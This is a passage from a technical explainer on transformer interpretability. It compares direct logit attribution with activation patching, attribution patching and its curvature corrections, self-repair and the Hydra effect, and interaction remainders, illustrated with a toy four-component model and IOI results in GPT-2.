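Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared noising and denoising by ranking every attention head by its average effect under each. The Spearman correlation between two rankings is 1 if they agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Task and corruption | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
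| IOI, names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, pABC prompts | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, pABC prompts | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The rankings agree better when the two prompts are closer, which fits the upper limit. But a rank correlation gives every head equal weight, and most heads have little to do with IOI, so some of the disagreement may be reordering among heads whose effects are close to 0. The individual scores show that this cannot explain all of it. The table below lists nine heads from the IOI circuit, with their average scores in logits over 1,000 pairs of clean and pABC prompts and their ranks among all 144 heads.

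| Head | Group | Denoising | Interaction | Noising | Denoising rank | Noising rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 9.0 | Backup Name Mover | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
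| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate Token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 4.11 | Previous Token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Head 9.9 is the real counterpart of N. Patching its clean output into a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, but corrupting that output in a clean run lowers it by only 0.294. Head 9.6 is a more extreme case, since noising it raises the logit difference by 0.473. Someone who looked only at noising effects would count this head, one of the circuit's three Name Movers, among the heads that hurt performance.

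The four backup heads that behave like Name Movers also rank lower by noising (20th, 15th, 21st and 128th) than by denoising (4th, 5th, 6th and 12th).

Denoising fails for the heads that detect and signal the repeated name. When heads are ranked by noising, all nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads are in the top 26, and the published circuit has 26 heads. When they are ranked by denoising, only head 5.5 is in the top 26, at rank 19. Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain that a pABC prompt has no repeated name for these heads' signal to refer to. The prompt also usually contains neither "Mary" nor "John". Even if the inserted signal redirected the Name Movers' attention, they would copy some other name, and the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" would barely change. These heads behave like one input to an AND gate whose other input is the pair of names, so both must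 be present to have much effect.

The sign of the interaction is thus a clue to a head's role. It is clearly negative for the Name Movers and most of the backups that resemble them, and positive for the heads whose function depends on the rest of the clean prompt. But the Negative Name Movers and the Induction heads both have positive interactions, even though they relate to the rest of the circuit quite differently. Telling such cases apart requires patching several heads at once.

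The denoising effect also varies so much across prompt pairs that, for 22 of the 26 circuit heads, its standard deviation is larger than its average. The average over 1,000 pairs is precise, but it may not describe the effect for any individual pair well.

Choosing prompts on which the two directions agree does not solve the problem. Swapping names raises the correlation to 0.919 partly because neither direction then detects the Induction heads. Patching in both directions with pABC prompts is a better use of the same computing time. It doubles the number of patched runs and gives every head's interaction without any further runs.

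### The choice of corruption and metric

Zhang and Nanda examined how much patching results also depend on the method used to corrupt the prompt and the metric used to measure the effect. They tested only denoising.

Token replacement corrupts a prompt by exchanging the important words for similar ones, as in the swapped-name prompts. The other method keeps the words and adds random Gaussian noise to their embeddings, the vectors the model first assigns to them. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used noise to study how GPT-2 XL recalls facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and found that early-middle MLP layers mattered most. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with 145 pairs of factual prompts, restoring several neighbouring MLP layers at a time. They found a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but it was no longer prominent with token replacement. Across the window sizes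 they tried, noise gave peaks two to five times as high.

On IOI, they corrupted S2 in 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. Measured by probability, token replacement detected one of the three Name Movers and three of the four S-Inhibition heads, while noise detected no Name Movers and two S-Inhibition heads. Every detected head belonged to the published circuit, but under noise Duplicate Token head 0.10 appeared to hurt performance, contrary to what Wang and colleagues had found.

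Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model in states that real text never produces, and they offer some evidence. On clean prompts, the Name Movers give 58% of their attention to the indirect object. When token replacement swaps a name, they attend just as strongly to the new indirect object. When noise is added instead, they give 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the clean outputs of the S-Inhibition heads recovers 104% of the logit difference under token replacement, but only 49% under noise, so the noise has evidently damaged something besides the information about who is the subject. Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement wherever a suitable replacement exists.

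The choice of token to corrupt matters at least as much. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted S2, they missed most of the Name Movers whichever method they used. They detected all three with almost every combination of method and measure when they corrupted S1 and the indirect object instead. Failing to detect a head in one experiment is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use it.

Probability was a poor measure for denoising because it cannot fall below 0. With swapped names, the corrupted model gives the original indirect object an average probability of 3%, so no patch can lower it by more than 0.03 on average. The threshold for detecting a harmful head was a drop of 0.027. Patching Negative Name Mover 11.10 lowered the probability by only 0.022, so the head was detected using logit difference but not using probability. On pABC prompts, the corrupted probability is only 0.05%, and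 neither Negative Name Mover was detected using probability.

Using probability as the metric also distorts the size of positive effects. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

Heimersheim and Nanda also describe a weakness of the logit difference. With swapped names, it starts out negative, so a patch that simply damages the model and leaves it undecided between the names moves it up towards 0, which looks like partial recovery. Checking the two names' logits separately exposes this. Heimersheim and Nanda still trust the logit difference most when measures disagree, but they suggest computing several, since this adds little computation compared with running the model.

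### Attribution patching

To avoid one run per component, researchers often estimate patching effects from gradients. Despite the similar name, attribution patching is a different method from both activation patching and direct logit attribution. It treats the rest of the model as a straight line in the component's output and multiplies the slope by the change. Let δ be a component's clean output minus its corrupted output, and g the gradient of Y with respect to that output. Then

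estimated effect = g · δ

g comes from the clean run for noising and from the corrupted run for denoising. Computing δ and g for every component takes one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass. Nanda estimates that this takes about 30,000 times less compute than exactly patching each head in GPT-2 XL separately at each of 100 positions.

In the example, the method is exact for N because Y is linear in n when d is fixed. The slope is 0.25 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run. Multiplying each slope by the change of 2 in n gives the true effects, 0.5 and 2.0.

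It fails for D. Following D's influence through N and B gives

Y = 3.5d − 1.5d² + p

At d = 1 the slope is 0.5, so attribution patching estimates a noising effect of 0.5. At d = 0 the slope is 3.5, so it estimates a denoising effect of 3.5. The true effect is 2.0 in both cases. Attribution patching is therefore badly wrong for D, which has no interaction, even though it is right for N, which has the only interaction in the model. This is possible because an interaction comes from curvature between the component's change and the bypass's change, while the error of attribution patching comes from curvature along the component's own change.

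In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) made an early comparison of attribution patching with exact patching, scoring the connections between components in a small model that completes Python docstrings. The estimated and exact effects had an R² of 0.27, so one accounted for only 27% of the variation in the other. On average, the estimates were about twice as large as the exact effects. For the connections with the worst estimates, they moved the connection's value gradually from clean to corrupted and found that the result curved away from the straight line that attribution patching assumes.

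That figure is for connections in one small model and may not apply to whole heads. The estimates were also more useful than their accuracy suggests, since ranking connections by them recovered published circuits better on two of three tasks than a search that used exact patching. Still, an individual score from this method is not a reliable measurement. Nanda also presents the method as a way to generate hypotheses, and reports that it works reasonably well for small changes, such as the output of one head, and badly for large ones, such as the whole residual stream.

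Syed and colleagues also note that the method gives no useful estimates when the metric is KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's whole output distribution is from the clean one. KL divergence is 0 in the clean run and can't be negative, so the clean run is at a minimum. Every gradient there is therefore 0, and so is every estimate.

False negatives are the most harmful errors when screening components, because the researcher never goes on to examine a component whose score is mistakenly low. Kramár and colleagues identify two causes. The first is the softmax that turns a head's attention scores into weights. When a weight is already close to 0 or 1, the gradient through the softmax is almost 0, even though a large enough change in the scores would still change the weight. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest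 of the model.

The second cause is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. If the direct effect is +1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1, but overestimating the size of the indirect effect by a tenth reduces the estimated total to 0.01. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. Blocking a layer that carries part of the indirect effect disrupts the cancellation. They then check the highest-scoring components by exact patching, in descending order of score, which removes false positives.

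Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, go after the curvature itself by adding the next term of the Taylor series. With the signs used here,

corrected effect = g · δ − ½ δᵀHδ

where H is the Hessian of Y with respect to the component's own output. For D in the clean run, g · δ is 0.5 and the second derivative is −3, so the corrected effect is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0. The correction is exact because Y is quadratic in d. In a real model higher-order terms remain, and if the change is large the correction can overshoot. Zhang and Wang's answer is to divide the change into several steps and correct each one separately.

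Computing the full Hessian would be impractical, but the formula needs only the product Hδ, which a second backward pass gives. Zhang and Wang show that this calculation must include the whole network after the component. When they used only the curvature of a neuron's own activation function, the error exceeded 750%, which was worse than with no correction.

The error was an average over the five components with the largest exact effects, expressed as a percentage of the range of exact effects. The measure of behaviour was the log-probability of the correct token.

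| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected, one step | Corrected, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

The third row shows the overshoot, where a single step more than doubled the error. The correction hardly helped on factual recall, where the estimates remained poor.

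Head 4.11 shows what such an error can do to a circuit. On IOI prompts with swapped names, exact patching ranked it 7th of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and placed it 27th, so a researcher who kept the top 20 heads would have lost it. The corrected estimate moved it up to 12th. Like D, it is an early component that acts through later ones. (Zhang and Wang call it a duplicate-token head, but Wang and colleagues classify it as a Previous Token head.)

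Zhang and Wang divide the size of the correction by the original estimate and treat a high ratio as a warning that the estimate may be unreliable. They suggest a threshold of 0.3, and the ratio for 4.11 was 1.32. On Pythia-410M, that threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

The correction is less practical than you would expect from its accuracy figures. By Zhang and Wang's count, it takes two backward passes for each head and prompt, or ten with five steps, and the warning ratio requires the same product Hδ. An exact patch of the same head takes one forward pass and has no approximation error. For a short list of doubtful heads, checking them by exact patching, as Kramár and colleagues do, seems safer and less compute-intensive.

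## Why do the two scores disagree about the same component?

The two scores can disagree because patching a component can change the outputs of later components, and only activation patching counts those changes. In the four-component example, D scores 0 under DLA and 2.0 under patching, while N scores 2.0 under DLA and 0.5 under patching.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) call the patching effect a component's total effect and define separate interventions to isolate its direct and indirect parts. The direct-effect intervention replaces the component's output and holds every later component at its original output. The indirect-effect intervention leaves the component's output alone and gives the later components the outputs they would have had after the replacement.

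Removing N's output while holding B at 0 lowers the logit difference by 2.0, so N's direct effect is 2.0. Keeping N's output at 2 while setting B's to 1.5, the value it takes when N is removed, raises the logit difference by 1.5. N's indirect effect is so −1.5, and its total effect is 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5. D's direct effect is 0 and its indirect effect is 2.0. In a real model, the direct and indirect effects add up exactly to the total only if the final normalisation scale stays fixed.

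### Four combinations of scores

| DLA | Patching effect | Example | Usual reading | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | P (0.6 and 0.6) | It writes to the output and later components hardly respond | Helpful and harmful indirect effects cancel |
| Low | High | D (0 and 2.0) | It works through later components | It changes the normalisation scale, or the inserted value is so unusual that later components malfunction |
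| High | Low | N (2.0 and 0.5) | Later components make up for its loss | Later components were already erasing its output, or it writes the same thing on both prompts |
| Low | Low | B (0 and 0) | It plays no part on these prompts | It is an inactive backup, or another component carries the same signal |

"High" and "low" refer to size here, but the signs can differ too, as they do for Name Mover 9.6.

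Further measurements can separate many of these causes. The contrast score identifies a component that writes the same thing on both prompts, and recomputing the normalisation scale identifies one that acts through that scale. Comparing later components' DLA scores before and after a patch shows which of them responded to it. Detecting an inactive backup like B requires removing N as well.

### Components that work through others

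Early MLPs often have D's pattern of scores. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) told Llama 3.2 1B to answer multiple-choice questions as, for example, an "Asian student" or a "good student". For each of ten persona pairs, they selected questions the model got right under one persona and wrong under the other. They then patched outputs from the correct run into the incorrect one. MLP layers 1 to 3 and attention layers 9 to 11 had consistently high total effects.

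Swapping a component's output only in the final residual stream, just before the last normalisation, isolated its direct effect. Only MLPs near the end of the network had any direct effect on the answer, so the early MLPs must have affected it through later components. Patching the first MLP at the persona's token alone had nearly the same effect as patching it at every position, so later attention heads must have carried most of that effect to the answer's position.

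*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* compares direct and total effects in a much larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, with 80 layers of 64 heads each. The researchers used questions from six topics in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark on which the model answers A, B, C or D. They scored every head and MLP at the last position by DLA, subtracting the mean over the four letters. When they averaged the scores over 128 prompts, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect.

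The researchers then measured each component's total effect by denoising. They inserted its output from one question into the model's run on another question with a different answer, and measured how much the logit of the first question's correct letter rose. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. The largest direct effect came from L40 H62 (head 62 of layer 40), a "correct letter" head, which attends to the label of the right answer and copies it to the output.

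The researchers had no satisfying explanation for this gap. They suggested, without testing, that later layers may weaken logits that are already too strong, that mixing activations from two prompts may have unintended effects, or that fixing the normalisation scale may have distorted the direct effects. The last explanation seems least likely, because they also report that patching any one component usually changes the final scale only slightly. Patching all 45 components together recovered most of the model's accuracy, so the set as a whole carries the answer.

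Head L24 H18 had the opposite pattern, with a total effect far above its direct effect. It attends from the last position to the text of the correct answer and moves information about that text to the last position. The correct letter heads then attend to a letter based on this information, and most of L24 H18's effect passes through them.

L24 H18 was on the list only because it also writes something useful directly to the output. A head that did the same job without any direct contribution would have scored 0, and the initial search would have missed it. The researchers searched for earlier components separately, by looking for what feeds the correct letter heads.

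### The Hydra effect

N's pattern of scores was the more surprising one when researchers first found it on a large scale. McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, removing a layer did less damage than its direct effect. Their prompts were 1,209 unfinished factual statements, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. The result was surprising because removing a component can also disrupt later components, so one would expect the damage to be at least as large as the direct effect.

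"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" removed one attention layer or MLP at a time, replacing its output with outputs from 15 other prompts, and compared every layer's direct effect before and after. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the predicted token. The paper calls this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

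They also saw a different change in late MLPs, which wrote against the predicted token in the unmodified run and did so less when an attention layer that favoured the token was removed. Both responses reduce the damage, but they imply different things about the original computation, as a simplified version of their toy model shows. Suppose x writes an amount u towards the right token. A later component could erase whatever x writes by writing its negative, so the output is 0 with or without x. Or it could act as a backup and write u only when x is missing, so the output is u either way. Removing x has no effect in either case, but x's contribution reached the output only in the backup case.

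McGrath and colleagues measured the overall response to removing an attention layer by adding up the changes in direct effect across all later layers. They then fitted a straight line relating this sum to the removed layer's direct effect. At layer 23 of 32, the line explained 92% of the variance across prompts. Almost all of the response at that depth came from MLPs reducing their erasure, so the 92% is strong evidence that the response is predictable but weak evidence that other attention layers compensate for the missing one. Compensation by attention layers was more common earlier in the network.

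The repair was also incomplete, restoring about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where the response was strongest. Wang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2 developed backup heads because it was trained with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. But Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still developed self-repair.

### How repair happens

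Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual heads on ordinary text instead of prompts from one task. Their formula is

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Replacing a head's output changes the correct token's logit by Δlogit and the head's own direct effect by ΔDE. Self-repair is the difference, Δlogit − ΔDE. For example, if a head has a direct effect of 0.5, its replacement output has none, and the logit falls by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

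For N, the formula gives −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5, exactly what B adds. For D, it gives −2.0 − 0 = −2.0, because N stops writing when D is removed. Rushing and Nanda count a negative result for a head with a positive direct effect as downstream breakage. The formula gives only the net of breakage and repair, so a head whose removal caused 1.0 of each would have a self-repair of 0.

In tests of Pythia-1B on a million tokens, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on average. The amount varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head, and sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single clear explanation, but they identified two mechanisms that account for part of it.

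One reason the scores disagree is the final normalisation. Removing a head's output usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the model divides by a smaller scale and every remaining contribution grows. This is the frozen-scale error described earlier, which is usually larger for a single logit than for a logit difference. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the new scale raises every remaining contribution by 2%. The logit falls to 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a loss of only 0.21, so the change in scale offsets 0.29 of the expected 0.5 loss.

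Pythia models run each layer's attention and MLP in parallel, so only the normalisation comes after a head in the last layer. Rushing and Nanda still found self-repair for such heads. For one such head in Pythia-160M, the normalisation scale fell on 91% of the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest. They estimate that the scale change can offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but warn that the estimate is not precise. Elsewhere in the paper they give 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

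They call the other mechanism anti-erasure. If an early component adds 1.0 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. They found individual MLP neurons that behave like the later component. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, a single neuron often made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect. The neurons responsible change with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was strongest.

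Anti-erasure changes how to interpret a high DLA score combined with a low patching effect. If later neurons partly erase a head's output, the head never contributed its full DLA score to the final answer. Dao and colleagues found an extreme case, which they call clean-up, in a small transformer.

Neither mechanism fully explains a head that starts copying names once the Name Movers are gone. Rushing and Nanda speculate that several heads may be able to do the same task, and that the earliest one's output signals to the later ones that it is done. In support, they report that the Backup Name Movers copy names in some ordinary text, and that these heads also start copying when they receive the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read. But Previous Token and Induction heads don't seem to have such backups, so the idea can't apply to every head.

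### Is repair a response to the size of the intervention?

Removing a component tests only one changed value of its output, so it cannot show whether a later component switches on or adjusts gradually. When D is active, B writes 1.5 − 0.75n, where n is N's output. A switch that writes 1.5 when n is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise would give the same results as B in a removal test, since both write 0 when n is 2 and 1.5 when n is 0. Halving N's output to 1 distinguishes them, because B then writes 0.75 and the switch writes 0.

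*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that earlier studies of self-repair could not distinguish these cases, and that many of the components they found were adjusting gradually. On this view, the repair comes from a dependence already active in the unmodified model, and the amount of repair a study observes depends on how strong the intervention is.

The researchers tested this on four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model judged whether a statement was true or false, and each true statement had a false partner that differed in only one fact. In every model, they found one or two MLP neurons, the "core", that accounted for much of the verdict. Swapping the core's values between partner statements removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict.

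They then varied the strength of the intervention. Let a be a core neuron's normal activation, m the midpoint between a and its activation on the partner statement, and v the value that the experimenter inserts. The dose is

λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes its information about which statement is true, and −1 gives it the value it has on the partner statement. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on one statement and 2 on its partner, so their mean, m, is 3. Changing the activation from 4 to zero gives a dose of (0 − 3)/(4 − 3) = −3, which reverses the neuron's signal and triples its strength rather than removing it.

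At each dose, the researchers measured how much a later neuron or other direction in the model contributed to the right verdict. They describe this contribution, E, by a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

If γ is negative, the later direction contributes more as the core contributes less, and is called a counterweight. B is a counterweight. If a dose of 1 means n = 2 and a dose of −1 means n = 0, B's contribution at dose λ is 0.75 − 0.75λ.

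Of the 81 directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 were counterweights and 16 moved the same way as the core. The researchers chose all 81 because they promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for other parts of the models. One neuron in Gemma went from opposing the right verdict by 2.1 in the clean run to supporting it by 3.9 at a dose beyond −1. Its opposition in the clean run is hard to reconcile with a backup that stays inactive until needed.

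The researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used it to predict the contributions at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. But these doses lie between the fitted ones, and a quadratic curve through the same three points predicted the contributions better. The result supports a smooth, roughly linear response and makes a sharp switch unlikely, but it doesn't show that the response is exactly linear. Past a dose of −1, the response levels off and the line no longer predicts it well.

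They repeated the test on IOI in GPT-2 small, treating Name Movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and swapping the two names. Seven of the ten heads they tested in layers 10 and 11 followed the line, all with negative slopes.

| Head | Role | Slope γ | Follows the line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup Name Mover | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup Name Mover | −0.084 | Yes |
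| 10.0 | Name Mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.6 | Backup Name Mover | −0.012 | No |
| 10.1 | Backup Name Mover | −0.004 | No |

Head 10.7's slope is more than twice the sum of the other nine slopes, so most of the measured compensation comes from this head. It lowers the correct name's logit, but by less when the Name Movers write less, which is anti-erasure in an attention head.

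The heads at the bottom of the table fit the argument less well. Heads 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10, three of the four backups that behave most like Name Movers, barely responded. This is possibly because a dose of 0 removes only the difference between the two names. The core still writes whatever is common to both, including any sign that it has copied a name, so a head that responds when that sign is missing would not respond here. If so, we can learn little about true backups from this experiment.

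A head can also have a negative slope without reducing support for the right answer. Head 10.0 is a Name Mover, so its slope means only that it contributes more to the right name when 9.6 and 9.9 contribute less. A head's contribution in the clean run determines whether it was already reducing support for the answer. B contributes nothing in the clean run and still has a negative slope.

The dose argument helps explain why repair looks noisy. Replacing a head's output with an average gives a different dose on each pair of prompts. The dose fell outside the range from −1 to 1, where the linear relationship holds, on 8% of pairs for head 9.9 and 40% for head 9.6. Two studies could therefore report different amounts of repair for the same head just because their replacements differ in strength. But the researchers did not reanalyse the earlier studies at known doses, so how much of the noise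 this explains is unknown.

Normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation that the researchers checked in these experiments. This is consistent with the 30% figure because removing a signal usually shortens the residual stream, while exchanging it for its opposite doesn't necessarily do so.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* claims that self-repair has a single explanation, but one main task and ten heads in GPT-2 are too little evidence for that claim. It does show that a later component's response can look like a reaction to damage when it is part of the model's normal operation. The two scores still differ whether the response is a reaction to damage or normal operation.

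### Which score suits which question?

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) argue in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* that DLA is better for finding heads that fail to resolve conflicting evidence. They gave models worked examples such as "8 ? 6 = 14" and asked them to work out what the question mark stood for. One example used a different operation from the rest. When this example changed Qwen3-4B's answer from right to wrong, the wrong answer followed its operation 81% of the time.

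Jiao and colleagues propose that heads in the early and middle layers detect the conflict and heads in the late layers fail to resolve it. Suppose an experimenter patches an early head with its output from a run without the odd example. The late heads then have less conflict to resolve, so the answer improves. Activation patching gives the early head a high score even though its role isn't to resolve conflicts, and Jiao and colleagues count this as a false positive. They instead looked for heads whose direct contribution shifted most from the correct operation towards the wrong one when the odd example was present. Most of these "susceptible" heads were in late layers.

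The argument is sound for this question, but it supports measuring direct effects over total effects more than it supports DLA over patching. The early head's patching score correctly measures its total effect, as D's score of 2.0 does. Patching a head's output only in the final residual stream, as Poonia and Jain did, would also have separated the late heads from the early ones.

The main reply is that a direct contribution, like N's, doesn't show that the model needs the component. Jiao and colleagues accept that DLA doesn't guarantee causal influence, so they checked their susceptible heads by switching them off. The table gives the relative change in accuracy on prompts with one odd example.

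| Model | Top 5 heads off | Top 8 off | Top 10 off | 10 random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +10.3% | +8.4% | +8.2% | −4.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.6% | +1.9% | +1.9% | −4.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.9% | +4.3% | +1.3% | −4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.3% | +2.0% | +1.4% | −4.9% |

Switching off the susceptible heads improved results in every case, while switching off random heads made them worse. But the gains were large only in the smallest model, and four of the six Llama gains were smaller than their reported margins of error. The heads were also switched off as a group, so the test doesn't show that any particular head causes wrong answers.

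DLA is therefore better for identifying which components contributed directly to the answer in a given run, while patching is better for predicting what the model would do if one of them changed. Neither is enough to determine which components are important. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component with a large direct effect is important or irrelevant if the model fully repairs its loss. McGrath and colleagues raise a similar question about whether responsibility lies with the layer that acts in the intact network or with the layers that would replace it.

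Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about what this means for finding circuits, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest, and one that loses much of its measured effect to repair should still stand out. They make an exception for narrow tasks, where repair can be complete or can overcompensate. IOI is such a task, as the noising effect of Name Mover 9.6 showed.

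## What is the attribution remainder, and how is it computed?

The attribution remainder is the part of a measured effect that the component scores do not account for. The term does not appear to be established, and here it covers two differences. The component remainder is one component's patching effect minus its DLA score. The set remainder is the effect of patching several components together minus the sum of the effects of patching each one alone.

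### The two differences

Write Y(S) for the logit difference in the clean run when every component in a set S holds its corrupted output. With nothing patched, this is Y(∅), the clean logit difference. The patching effect of a set is

E(S) = Y(∅) − Y(S)

For a single component c, E(c) is the ordinary noising effect. The two remainders are

component remainder: ρ(c) = E(c) − DLA(c)

set remainder: R(S) = E(S) − [sum of E(c) over the components in S]

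DLA here means the contrast score, clean minus corrupted.

| Component | Patching effect | DLA | Component remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2.0 | 0 | +2.0 |
| N | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Sum | 3.1 | 2.6 | +0.5 |

D's remainder is 2.0 because N's contribution falls by that amount when D is patched. N's remainder is −1.5 because B adds 1.5 when N is patched. The component remainder is therefore the negative of the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda measure.

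Patching all four components together turns the clean run into the corrupted run, so the joint effect is 2.6. The separate effects sum to 3.1, so the set remainder is 2.6 − 3.1 = −0.5. Patching just N and B leaves only P writing, so the logit difference falls from 2.6 to 0.6, a joint effect of 2.0. Their separate effects are 0.5 and 0, so here the sum understates the joint effect, and the set remainder is 2.0 − 0.5 = +1.5.

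Once an experimenter has every single-component effect, the set remainder takes only one more patched run per prompt pair.

*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) measures the same quantity but calls it "interaction", and computes it for one head and one MLP at a time in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The "AtP residual" in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) is the exact patching effect minus its gradient estimate, which is a different quantity. Exact patching reduces that residual to zero but doesn't change either remainder.

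### How the two remainders are linked

Suppose the experimenter patches every component at once. No component is left to recompute its output, so the final stream changes only by the sum of the components' own changes. If the final normalisation scale is also fixed, the logit difference changes by the sum of the contrast scores:

E(all) = sum of DLA(c)

Subtracting the sum of the separate patching effects from both sides gives

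R(all) = sum of DLA(c) − sum of E(c) = −[sum of ρ(c)]

In the example, this is −(2.0 − 1.5) = −0.5, as before.

The identity requires the set to include every component that writes to the stream. If it does not, the components outside S still recompute. Let I(S) be the further loss of logit difference that their responses cause, which is negative if they make up for some of the damage. Then

R(S) = I(S) − [sum of ρ(c) over the components in S]

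When S contains N and B, neither D nor P responds, so I(S) is 0 and the set remainder is 0 − (−1.5) = +1.5. When S contains only N, B's response makes I(S) equal to N's component remainder of −1.5, so the set remainder is 0, as it is for any single component. The extra term matters in most IOI experiments because researchers usually patch only heads and let the MLPs recompute.

The identity also fails when the final normalisation scale changes. Let s be the clean scale and s′ the scale after the joint patch. Let L₀ be the sum of the patched run's DLA scores calculated at the clean scale, which is roughly the corrupted logit difference. The model actually divides by s′, so

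R(all) = −[sum of ρ(c)] − (s/s′ − 1) × L₀

As with sums of contrast scores, the extra term hardly matters on average with pABC prompts but can matter with swapped names. The normalisations inside the earlier layers don't cause this problem, because they are part of how each component computes its output.

A varying scale can also give a component a non-zero remainder when no later component responds to it.

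An experimenter can hold the scale fixed by rerunning the patched model with the divisors from the clean run. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this while studying how much more each head in GPT-2 small matters once the three Name Movers are removed. With the divisors fixed, the eight Backup Name Movers kept about 80% of their increase, while the average increase among the other heads fell below zero. Rescaling had therefore produced some of the apparent interaction, but not most of the backups' share.

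Fixing the scale makes the identity exact but does not make the remainders small. Baroni and colleagues tried attribution patching on their version of GPT-2 small without normalisation, and the estimates were no more accurate than on the original model. They conclude that other nonlinear parts of the transformer probably cause the errors. Those parts can also produce remainders.

### Splitting the set remainder into interactions

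A set remainder is a single number, but many different interactions may contribute to it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that it splits exactly into one term for each group of two or more components in the set:

E(C) = [sum of E(c) over the components in C] + [sum of xINT(T) over the groups T in C with at least two members]

The second sum is the set remainder. Each term, which they call a cross-component interaction, is

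xINT(T) = −[sum of (−1)^(|T| − |R|) × Y(R) over all subsets R of T]

Here |T| is the number of components in T, and the subsets R include both ∅ and T itself. For a pair A and B, the formula becomes

xINT(A, B) = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(A, B) − Y(∅)

The interaction term for components A and B is how much A's patching effect changes when B is already patched, which equals how much B's effect changes when A is already patched. For three components, the term is how much the interaction between two of them changes when the third is already patched.

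The proof adds up the terms for every non-empty group in C. The output of each partly patched run appears equally often with a plus and a minus sign, so these outputs cancel and only Y(∅) and Y(C) remain. Gong and colleagues note that the algebra is a standard Möbius transform, a tool from combinatorics that rewrites a function of sets as a sum of contributions from their subsets.

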